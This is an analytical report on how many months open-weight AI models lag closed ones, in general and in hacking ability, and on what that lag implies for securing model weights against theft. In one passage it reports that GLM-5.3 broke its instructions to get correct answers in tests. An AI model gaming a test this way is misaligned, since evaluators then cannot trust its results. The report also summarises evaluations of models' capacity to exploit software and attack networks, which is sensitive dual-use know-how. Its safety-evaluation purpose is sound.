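| Sept 2026 | Mozilla | METR task lengths | 4.4 |
| Sept 2026 | Epoch AI | Furniture photos | 7 |
| Dec 2026 | Raschka | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

Most of this evidence fits a lag of four to eight months. The lower half of that range applies to scores on well-known public tests, and the upper half applies to tasks that developers have had less chance to prepare for. The private-test estimate goes up to ten months, which is probably too high because the closed developers had access to some of the questions. The three-month estimate for December 2026 is below the range, but it comes from a general index. The estimates from private and unusual tests all predate Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the study of 17 benchmarks is right that public tests understate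 the lag by almost half, K3.1 Pro would be between five and six months behind on private tests.

The evidence for a trend in the lag is weaker. UK AISI found that the lag narrowed for a year and a half up to January 2025, and the study of 17 benchmarks also found it was smallest then. Since then, whether the lag has grown or shrunk has depended on the test. Raschka's estimates of the lag at release fall from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the lag was already 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024.

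Cloutier and colleagues do find that open-weight models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras, and in each new era open-weight models caught up with the first leading closed model in about half the time it took in the era before. In the era of reasoning models this took 8.5 months, from o1-preview to the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

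Three eras is a very small sample, and the result depends on when an open model is judged to have caught up. The study of 17 benchmarks counts the original DeepSeek-R1 as matching o1-preview on several thresholds after 4.3 months. Using that figure instead of 8.5 months, the lag did not shrink between the last two eras. Closed developers also keep releasing newer models while open developers catch up. By Cloutier and colleagues' count, OpenAI and Anthropic have released a new leading model every 51 days on average in the current era, compared with every 120 days in the one before.

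The differences between tasks are clearer than any trend over time. Open-weight models are closest in coding. According to Mozilla, whose figures here come mostly from the models' developers, Kimi K3 led in building website interfaces and was half a point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of computer terminal tasks. Closed models have a larger lead in work with very long documents. When models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. Closed models also lead in professional knowledge work. On a test graded by experts, Claude Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of Kimi K3. By the usual formula, Claude Fable 5 would win about 63% of direct comparisons between the two.

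The gap may be even wider in everyday use. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their own set of agent benchmarks. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better tools around the model, but largely to benchmarks being a limited guide to real work.

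## Is the lag the same for dangerous capabilities?

The case for protecting weights rests mainly on a few abilities that could do great harm: breaking into computer systems, helping someone make a biological weapon, and doing AI research without humans. A general index mixes these with many harmless skills, so the lag for the dangerous abilities could be longer or shorter than four to eight months.

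Evaluators have measured hacking far more thoroughly than the other two capabilities. In most tests since July 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. That is close to the general lag, but the best closed models are far ahead on the hardest tasks.

### Short tasks and a long attack

AISI has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023 but did not publish an estimate of the lag until July 2026. It tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) and GLM-5.2 (June), both candidates for the best at hacking when they came out.

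The first test was a set of 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program. The tasks have four levels of difficulty, from 18 that someone with a technical background but little security experience could do to eight that call for more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The same models matched when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and let the models work 20 times as long on each.

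The second test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. An attacker has to complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model even when it was new.

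AISI sums this up as a lag of four to seven months. V4 Pro's result on the simulated network implies a lag of at least seven months, which doesn't quite fit that range, but GLM-5.2 replaced V4 Pro as the leading open-weight model within two months.

AISI's internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The narrowing since then is fairly credible for the short tasks, because AISI used only those 70 tasks so that it could compare new models with old ones. But it compares last year's models with only two from this year.

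The lag looks shorter still if the attacker has a limited budget. A full-length attempt on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, the costs per task were:

| Open-weight model | Cost | Closed model it matched | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 | Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

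AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so real costs may differ. Every model had the same number of attempts in the tests, but an attacker could try a task about 45 times with V4 Pro for the price of one try with Opus 4.5. If an attack needs to work only once, the extra tries could make up for a good deal of missing skill.

AISI lists several limits to its tests. It made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably rates them slightly too low. It trusts the simulated networks less than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The networks also had no defenders, no security tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. When a model stalls partway through a network, the test can't show whether it lacks the hacking skill or just loses track during a long task.

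GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from February. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. The July study's most important limit is that it could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps as quickly.

### Kimi K3 and the hardest step

UK AISI and CAISI provided a first answer the same month, when they jointly tested Kimi K3 a few days before its weights were due. They used The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model has to write code that exploits it, and make that exploit as powerful as it can. They switched off the closed models' outer safeguards so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores. The closed models' average on ExploitBench comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study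 shows* (Shen, 2026).

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited all the way to running any code on the target | not reported | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the top two |

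Kimi K3 scores a bit less than half as high as the best closed models on ExploitBench, but it never achieves the outcome that matters most to an attacker, which is full control of the target. Both results come from the same 41 flaws. They differ because the benchmark checks up to 16 milestones for each flaw, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control, and the score is the share of milestones the model reaches. A model that reached the first five milestones every time and then got stuck would score 31% without ever taking over a target. The score is therefore a poor measure of whether a model can reach the last milestone, and the first five help an attacker much less than their share of the points suggests.

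Long attacks also magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose a model has the same chance of passing each of the 32 steps and must stop at its first failure. With a 99% chance per step, it would complete 73% of its attempts and average 27 steps. With a 95% chance, it would complete 19% and average 15 steps. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can often retry, but these numbers are fairly close to the measured ones. Kimi K3 may be only slightly less reliable at each step than the best closed models and still fail most of its attempts at the full attack.

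The security firm Irregular, which ran its own tests of the model, came to a similar view. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining gap less to missing knowledge than to difficulty staying on course through a long operation and recovering from setbacks. An evaluation cited by Lawfare found a similar pattern in the earlier Kimi K2.5, which was competitive on structured security tasks but weaker at discovering and exploiting flaws. The Decoder adds distillation as a possible cause, since closed models usually refuse to demonstrate their most advanced hacking skills, which leaves less for models trained on their outputs to learn.

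The joint test placed Kimi K3 "significantly below" the frontier. Earlier results on The Last Ones allow a rough estimate of the lag in months. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, between the averages of 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Opus 4.6 came out in February and Mythos Preview in April, and Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by July 27, so the lag was between three and six months.

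Measured by complete attacks, the lag is at the short end of the estimates. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in three of ten attempts, and that GPT-5.5 followed with two of ten. Between three and four months later, Kimi K3 finished it in one of ten. One success could be luck, but it shows that the model can complete the attack.

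Kimi K3 was many steps behind the closed models, but its lag in months was not unusually long. The closed models had gone from step 16 to step 28.5 in about five months, so even a short lag leaves a large gap in steps.

### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

The fairest way to compare the lag in hacking with the general lag is to have one evaluator rate the same model on both hacking and overall ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) does this. It rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months before GLM-5.2, and its hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, released four months before GLM-5.2. On this evidence, the lag was shorter for hacking than for overall ability.

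The score gap was still large. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, against 57% for Mythos Preview and 41% for GPT-5.5. On a second set of hacking challenges, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, Mythos Preview 66% and GPT-5.5 71%. Z.AI had published no hacking scores for GLM-5.2, so it probably had little reason to tune the model for these tests. However, the benchmarks are public, and there are only a few of them. In the joint test two weeks later, GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, so the setup alone can change a score by a few points.

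Z.AI launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August and advertised its security skills. By the company's own figures, reported in *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and analyzing software flaws, just above the 83.8% of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. On this test alone, the lag would be about two months or none. But SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security tests. Z.AI reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench. The first closed model at that level in CAISI's tests was Mythos Preview, so the lag there would be four months.

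Outside evaluators have confirmed the improvement, though not every number. Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as quoted in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

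In an analysis for Anthropic, Fasano and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated, complete exploits by itself, and they find that GLM-5.3 is also strong at this. Anthropic sells a competing product and gains if people think open-weight rivals are dangerous. But Epoch AI, which doesn't sell models, reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser. Kimi K3 had failed to complete any exploits in the July test. Within a month, an open-weight model that could do so was released, about four months after Mythos Preview.

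GLM-5.3 was still well short of the frontier on long attacks. Irregular found that it completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, which was the best result the firm had found so far for an openly available model but trailed the leading closed models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In separate tests, the model broke its instructions to get correct answers (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). Because the tests were separate, this doesn't cast doubt on the three successes, but it does show that a correct answer in a hacking test doesn't always prove the skill the test was meant to measure.

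Epoch AI's cyber index combines many such tests on one scale, like its general index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give these scores for October:

| Model | Released | Cyber index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed, limited release) | April 2026 | 165 |
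| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (closed) | by October 2026 | 171 |

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports the current lag, counting back from October to March and April. But GLM-5.3 had already been out for two months by October. When it launched in August, the first closed models to score at least 160 were about four months old, so Epoch's result is closer to the shorter estimates from AISI and CAISI than the headline suggests. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

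### Better-defended networks

By autumn the original simulated network had become too easy to separate the best models. AISI built three new ones with stronger defenses and used them to compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5. The result, in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), is that the two models are about equally good, and that no open-weight model had reached this level before. Faisal (2026) gives the scores in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*:

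| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with basic protections, attacker starts inside | 3 of 10 completed; average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 completed; average step 19 of 23 |
| Harder version, attacker starts outside | 1 of 10 completed | none completed; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Well-secured network with no known weakness | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

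Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards off, while Kimi K3.1 Pro ran as Moonshot offers it and refused nothing. A successful attack using Kimi cost about $42.

Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held since July. That figure seems to be measured to the model's launch in October. The lag is close to five months if measured to November 4, when Moonshot published the weights.

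The lag could also be longer than that. AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with only one closed model, and an earlier closed model may already have reached the same level. According to Epoch AI, Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks, and a difference that small would be hard to see with ten attempts per network. If Mythos Preview would have done as well on the new networks, the lag was nearly seven months. Either way, it is within the range AISI gave in July. The study also resolves the doubt AISI raised then, since open-weight models did repeat the April jumps and took no longer than usual to do so.

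The December study didn't cover exploit development, and Kimi K3.1 Pro may be further behind there. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. If the lag comes from that decision rather than a lack of skill, another developer could release an open-weight model that is less far behind.

The third network also shows that the closed frontier had moved on by the time Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with where it stood in June. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into the network in every attempt that ran to the end, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 never did. A test that one model always passes and another always fails can't show how many months separate them. Faisal reports that AISI expects today's closed frontier to reach open weights during 2027. A lag of four to seven months would put that in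 the first half of the year.

### Hacking compared with general capability

Four open-weight models from 2026 have estimates for both hacking and general capability. All the figures are lags at release, in months.

| Model | General capability | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 (Intelligence Index); 8 (CAISI) | 5 (short tasks); at least 7 (The Last Ones) |
| GLM-5.2 | 3 (Intelligence Index); 6 (CAISI); 7 (ECI) | 4 (CAISI); 4 (short tasks); 7 (The Last Ones) |
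| Kimi K3 | 3 (Progress Index) | 3 to 6 (The Last Ones) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 (Progress Index) | 5 to 7 (new networks) |

When CAISI used the same method to measure hacking and general capability, GLM-5.2 was two months closer to the frontier in hacking. Comparing Artificial Analysis's general indexes with AISI's simulated networks suggests instead that open-weight models are much further behind in hacking. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the general lag that Raschka found is less than half of even the shortest estimate for hacking. But the simulated networks are long tasks that developers can't easily prepare for, and open-weight models do worse on such tasks whatever the subject.

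The lag therefore seems to depend more on the kind of test than on whether the skill is dangerous. For hacking, four to seven months is a reasonable estimate of the lag at release. There is some evidence that it was longer in 2025, but none that closed developers have kept a lasting lead, although they have tried harder here than elsewhere to limit who can use their best models.

### Biology and AI research

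AISI cautions against applying its hacking results to other capabilities, and its July and December studies didn't measure the lag in biology. CAISI did test biology in its assessment of GLM-5.2, by asking the model sensitive biology questions and recording how often it answered and in how much detail. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models and less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a confident mistake counted as much as accurate advice. The test measures how willing a model is to help, so it can't be used to estimate the lag in months.

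The closest the same assessment comes to measuring ability in biology is its general science tests. On GPQA Diamond, which includes biology questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91%, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8 and only four points below GPT-5.5. On a set of science olympiad problems it scored 75%, against 83% for Mythos Preview. By these scores, open-weight models have nearly caught up in textbook knowledge. But making a biological weapon also takes practical laboratory skill, and written questions are a poor test of whether a model can guide someone through months of failed experiments. The lag in hacking was longest on long practical tasks, and the same could well be true in biology, but that is a guess. No one has measured the lag in biology, so it would be a mistake to assume that the four to seven months applies there.

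Open-weight models seem to be clearly behind closed ones at autonomous AI research, but the evidence doesn't show how long the lag is. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including research design, data analysis and short research reports, with about as much background as a new employee would get. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra performed best, but even they could not reliably meet Epoch's standards. Mantell and Stewart write that open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, the kind on which the closed models did best. The test was small, with one attempt at each task, and it covered research about AI rather than the training of new models.

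Programming is a large part of AI research, so CAISI's programming results give some indication of the lag there. On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 80% for Mythos Preview. It was also significantly worse than Opus 4.6, the model it matched in hacking, so it was more than four months behind on that test. AI research combines unfamiliar programming with long projects, and open-weight models are weak at both, so the lag in AI research is more likely to be above the figure for hacking than below it.

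## If the lag is a few months, how much can security protect?

Someone who steals a lab's best model gets something that everyone will be able to download in about four to eight months, if open-weight models keep catching up as they have. It seems to follow that even perfect weight security would protect only those months. The full argument has four premises:

1. Open-weight models reach each level of the closed frontier after a lag of L months.
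2. Better or worse weight security would not change that lag.
3. A thief gains only what the stolen model can do and the best free model can't.
4. Once free models catch up, the thief's advantage leaves no lasting effects.

The conclusion is that preventing a theft protects at most L months of advantage.

Suppose L is four months, and a criminal group steals a closed model on the day it comes out in January. The group has a better model than the public until May, when an equally good open-weight model appears and the stolen copy no longer gives it an advantage. Whatever the group did with the model before May makes no difference in the long run. Better security would have made the group wait until May like everyone else, but it would not have changed when the open-weight model appeared.

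L months is the upper limit, and many thefts would gain less. If the group steals the model two months after its release, it has only two months left, and it loses some of that time finding and setting up the chips to run it.

The conclusion follows from the four premises, but dropping one can change it a lot. For example, if stronger security delayed the open-weight model from May to September, security would protect eight months instead of four.

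### Who argues this

Several writers defend parts of this argument, though they mostly discuss access to AI in general. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, comes closest to applying it to theft. One reason he lists for stealing a lab's weights is to sell them to other governments, which might pay more than $100 million. He doubts the weights are worth that much, partly because they add little if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. He also thinks running the stolen model as a public service wouldn't be profitable, because a thief couldn't match the original developer's chips and economies of scale. But Banerjee uses the lag only to estimate the resale price, and he sees more value in stealing a model that its developer has not yet released.

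The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan make this argument most forcefully in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning efforts to stop dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. Nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly but partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck and that a hostile state can match the frontier within months. If nonproliferation can delay the spread by a few months at most, the urgent task is to strengthen hospitals, power grids and other weak targets against attacks.

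Kapoor and Narayanan are writing about government limits on what companies may release, but their reasoning mostly applies to lab security too, because a theft, like a release, puts a model into more hands before an open-weight equal exists. However, when they say the public is only months behind the frontier, they count API access as well as open weights. A developer can monitor API customers and cut them off, but it can't do either to a thief who has the weights, so only the part of their argument about open weights applies to theft.

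In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Toner explains why open-weight models will probably keep catching up. Training the best model costs more each year, but once someone has reached a given level of capability, the cost of reaching it again falls fast. She estimates that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land.

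Toner limits her argument to fixed levels of capability, such as the skill needed to help a novice attack a power grid. It doesn't apply to the frontier itself, which keeps moving and stays expensive. She also values the delay because it gives defenders time to prepare.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander puts the lag at about six months and considers this one reason why open-weight models pose a limited risk of an AI takeover. If the closed developers have their own models under control, they get six months to warn everyone and plan before an equally capable open-weight model exists. But that warning time is lost if someone steals a closed model and publishes it. A lag of a few months can therefore be a reason for more security, even though it makes security look hardly worthwhile to a company worried about competitors.

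### A simple model of one theft

The model below is only an illustration of how much a few months could be worth. It assumes that the closed frontier rises by a steady g points a month on a scale like the ECI, and that open-weight models follow the same path L months later.

On the day of the theft, the stolen model is gL points better than the best free one. It doesn't improve after that, while the free models gain g points a month, so after s months the thief's edge is:

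edge = g(L − s)

The edge reaches zero when s equals L. On a graph it forms a triangle with height gL and base L, so the total advantage over the whole period is the area of that triangle:

total = gL²/2

The unit is the point-month, a lead of one point for one month. Epoch AI's averages for early 2026, a lag of four months and a gap of eight points, suggest setting g at 2. Seven months is the upper end of the hacking estimates from AISI and Epoch AI.

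| With g = 2 | L = 4 months | L = 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Edge on the day of the theft | 8 points | 14 points |
| Edge after two months | 4 points | 10 points |
| Total advantage | 16 point-months | 49 point-months |

The longer lag is less than twice the shorter one, but the total is three times as large because a longer lag makes the edge both bigger and longer-lasting. A stolen model is four times as valuable with a lag of eight months as with a lag of four.

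The value of g is also uncertain. Epoch AI's trend since September 2024 is only about 1.2 points a month. At that rate, a four-month lag gives the thief an edge of fewer than five points, well short of the eight Epoch measured, while a seven-month lag gives about eight points and a total of 29 point-months. An eight-point edge is therefore consistent with both a fast frontier with a short lag and a slower frontier with a longer one, but the theft is worth almost twice as much in the second case.

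Real progress also comes in jumps. Suppose someone had stolen GPT-5.5 Pro on its release day, April 23, 2026. It scores 161.7 in Epoch's updated table, compared with 151.0 for Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model at the time, so the thief would have started almost 11 points ahead. GLM-5.2 would have cut that lead by only one point in June, and Kimi K3 would have cut it to about four points in July. By then the thief's advantage would have totaled about 30 point-months, almost twice what the model gives for an entire four-month lag. Each of these scores could be off by two or three points. Late April was also an unusually good time to steal a model because the closed frontier had just jumped, but a thief who already has access can wait for such a moment.

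### Repeated thefts and rival developers

The calculation so far assumes a single theft. If the lab's security stays poor, the thief can steal each new model, and the edge stays at gL, or eight points when L is four. Over a year this adds up to 96 point-months, compared with 16 for a single theft. A thief who gets in every two months would still have an average edge of six points, because the edge falls from eight to four between thefts.

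The lag therefore limits what one stolen model is worth, but not what a lab loses by staying insecure for years. This fits Toner's distinction, since any fixed level of capability soon becomes freely available, but a thief with lasting access keeps up with the frontier. Security protects each model for "only a few months", but a lab that keeps thieves out permanently also keeps them a few months behind the whole time.

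The gain also depends on what the thief already has. Suppose a rival developer's own best models trail the frontier by K months. If K is less than L, the rival has something better than the free models, and stolen weights improve its position by gK. If K is greater than L, the rival can download a free model that is better than its own, so the theft is worth gL. In general:

edge on the day of the theft = g × the smaller of K and L

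With g at 2 and L at 4, a rival two months behind that steals the model starts with an edge of four points. That edge shrinks steadily to zero over two months, for a total of four point-months, a quarter of what a thief with no models of its own would gain. Brundage estimates that no leading company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. If so, the top American labs have the least to gain from stealing each other's finished models. A criminal group or a government without a strong AI industry has the most to gain in points, provided it has the chips to run what it steals.

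A leading open-weight developer that publishes its best model as soon as it is ready is as far behind the frontier as the public is. If the developer instead has a better model that it hasn't published, K is smaller than L, and it would gain less from a theft than the published lag suggests.

### From months to task length

Points on an index are hard to picture, and the length of tasks that a model can do is easier to grasp. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it should complete half the time. Length here means how long a human expert needs, not how long the model takes. If the horizon at the frontier doubles every d months, then over a lag of L months it grows by a factor of:

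2^(L/d)

Mozilla's figures, a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months, imply that the closed frontier's time horizon is 1.74 times that of the best open-weight model. Mozilla puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so the best open-weight model of the time would have had a horizon of about seven hours. On Mozilla's reading, both kinds of model can do tasks that would take an expert well under seven hours, and neither can do tasks that would take more than 12, so stolen weights help mainly with tasks in between.

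That range understates the edge, because a time horizon is not a sharp limit. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. A model with a longer horizon should also fail less often on tasks that a weaker model can sometimes do. A thief who needs a long attack to work may benefit more from that reliability than from the longer horizon itself.

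The factor also depends on which doubling time one uses. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added longer tasks to the tests and reported three doubling times, depending on the starting year. They are shown here with Mozilla's:

| Doubling time | Factor for a 4.4-month lag | Factor for a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 5.5 months (Mozilla, closed models) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
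| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 2.8 | 5.3 |

If the fastest rate is right, a thief with a seven-month lead could take on tasks five times as long as those open-weight models can handle. The fast rates are also partly due to METR's newer tests, which lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. These changes shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Mythos Preview, METR warned that its tests can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Converting a lead in months into a difference in task length is therefore least reliable for the most capable models, which are also the ones most worth stealing.

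The same factor of 1.74 amounts to more hours as models improve. When the frontier is 12 hours, the difference is about five hours of expert work. At 120 hours, it would be about 50, even with no change in the lag. This is one way to defend RAND's view that protecting weights will become more important as models become more capable, since a constant lag of four months could become more valuable to a thief.

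### Muffett's case against securing weights

Muffett, by contrast, expects protecting weights to become less important. He bases this on attempts he saw up close to control Unix source code, cryptography, and copied music and films. He would happily use RAND's security measures for a company's personnel records, but he thinks they are useless for something as big as frontier AI.

His main example is Unix. Universities needed its source code for research, so AT&T, which owned Unix, supplied it under strict legal conditions that people largely ignored. Programmers copied and shared the code from about 1975 to 1995. By then Linux had become a credible free replacement, and most commercial versions of Unix died out or survived only in niches. Muffett concludes that companies should give their work away and stay ahead by innovating faster.

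This history contains two reasons for giving up on secrecy, and only the second depends on the lag. The first is that secrets leak, and if leaks are inevitable, money spent on preventing them is wasted, whether a free alternative is four months or 20 years away. But Muffett's examples don't show that leaks are inevitable for model weights. AT&T had to give universities the source code for them to use it, and record companies sold every customer a copy of the music, while a lab that sells access to a closed model doesn't hand over the weights. Weights can still leak, as Meta's and Mistral's did.

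Muffett's other reason is that a free substitute makes the secret worthless, which depends entirely on the lag. Unix is an odd example, because its substitute took about 20 years to arrive, and a secret that lasts that long may be well worth guarding. His case would be stronger if he relied on the lag of a few months in AI, but he doesn't measure it. He points out instead that less than two years after the first leak of a big company's model, people were running models with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers. That shows how fast large models became available, but not how close they were to the best closed ones.

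### Brundage's case for securing weights

Brundage disagrees with people he calls "security doomers", who think labs can't protect their AI from skilled state attackers, or that trying would slow research too much. He accepts that trying to protect everything would fail. He wants labs to be able to protect the weights of some models very well, and to find out how to do this cheaply.

He thinks this is feasible for reasons unrelated to the lag. He points out that few people need to handle weights directly, and he compares weights to the private keys that secure much of the internet. Billions of people rely on these keys every day, and some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet the organizations that hold them routinely keep them safe.

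Muffett and Brundage both appeal to cryptography but draw opposite lessons from it. Muffett is referring to the failure to control encryption software. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the US government restricted exports of the software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, but court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions. Brundage means the keys, which stayed secret even though everyone knew the methods. Weights resemble keys in that their owner can use them without showing them to anyone. But nobody can independently make a substitute for someone else's key, whereas an open-weight developer can build a model as good as the closed one. The comparison therefore supports Brundage on whether labs can protect weights, but doesn't settle whether protecting them is worthwhile.

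His answer to that question does depend on the lag. Writing soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, he considered the objection that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI's o1 for a few million dollars. He replied that the real cost was much higher, and that American companies would be further ahead by the time DeepSeek could afford far larger training runs, as long as the United States kept its export controls on chips. So far the evidence doesn't clearly support this prediction, because later estimates disagree about whether the lag has grown or shrunk. He gave a similar answer about distillation, arguing that DeepSeek's R1 was still weaker than OpenAI's best models even if it had learned from o1. That answer also depends on the lag, because OpenAI's remaining lead matters only if it lasts long enough to be useful.

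Brundage has a better reason that doesn't depend on the general lag. He expects there will always be some weights worth protecting, including those of models trained on very sensitive data or used for very sensitive work. An open-weight model may match such a model on every benchmark and still not replace it, because it lacks what the other model learned from secret files. Labs also need time to build this kind of protection, so it makes sense to develop the technology even if most of today's models don't need it.

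The lag limits how much research speed a company can give up for security. Brundage considers a security measure that slowed research by half untenable. At half speed, a lab loses four months of progress every eight months, which equals its entire lead over open-weight models at the low end of the estimates. With a 5% slowdown, losing four months would take more than six years. Brundage therefore wants governments and companies to share the cost of research into security methods that slow labs down less. One is confidential computing, in which chips protect data even while processing it. When he wrote, it couldn't yet handle the weights of a full-size commercial model.

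Brundage makes the stronger case on feasibility, though as of December 2026 no leading lab claims it can keep out the most capable states. A short lag supports Muffett's case on the value of security, but only for models that open-weight models will soon match, and only if the other premises hold.

### The premises open to doubt

The evidence best supports the premise that open-weight models follow closed ones within months, at least in general capability and hacking. The lag could grow if the leading open-weight developers fell behind or stopped publishing their best models.

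The others are less certain. Weight security could affect the lag if open-weight developers catch up partly by learning from closed models or by using stolen ones. A thief inside a lab could take an unreleased model, which may be months ahead of the public frontier that analysts use to measure the lag. And a few months with a better model could have lasting effects if the thief used it to speed up AI research or to carry out an attack that did irreversible damage. In each of these cases, security would protect more than L months of advantage.

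## Why do open models stay months behind, and will they?

The leading open-weight developers have about a tenth of the computing power of the leading closed ones, and they make up for much of the difference by learning from the closed labs. They read published research, hire people who know the methods and, by several accounts, train on the closed models' answers. Better security at the closed labs could block some of these routes. If that lengthened the lag, the lag couldn't be treated as a fixed limit on what security is worth, because it would depend partly on security.

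### A tenth of the computing power

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Mantell and Stewart report a similar imbalance between countries, with 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 going to the United States and about 10% to China. Labs use most of their computing power for experiments, so a developer with less of it tests fewer ideas and also trains smaller models.

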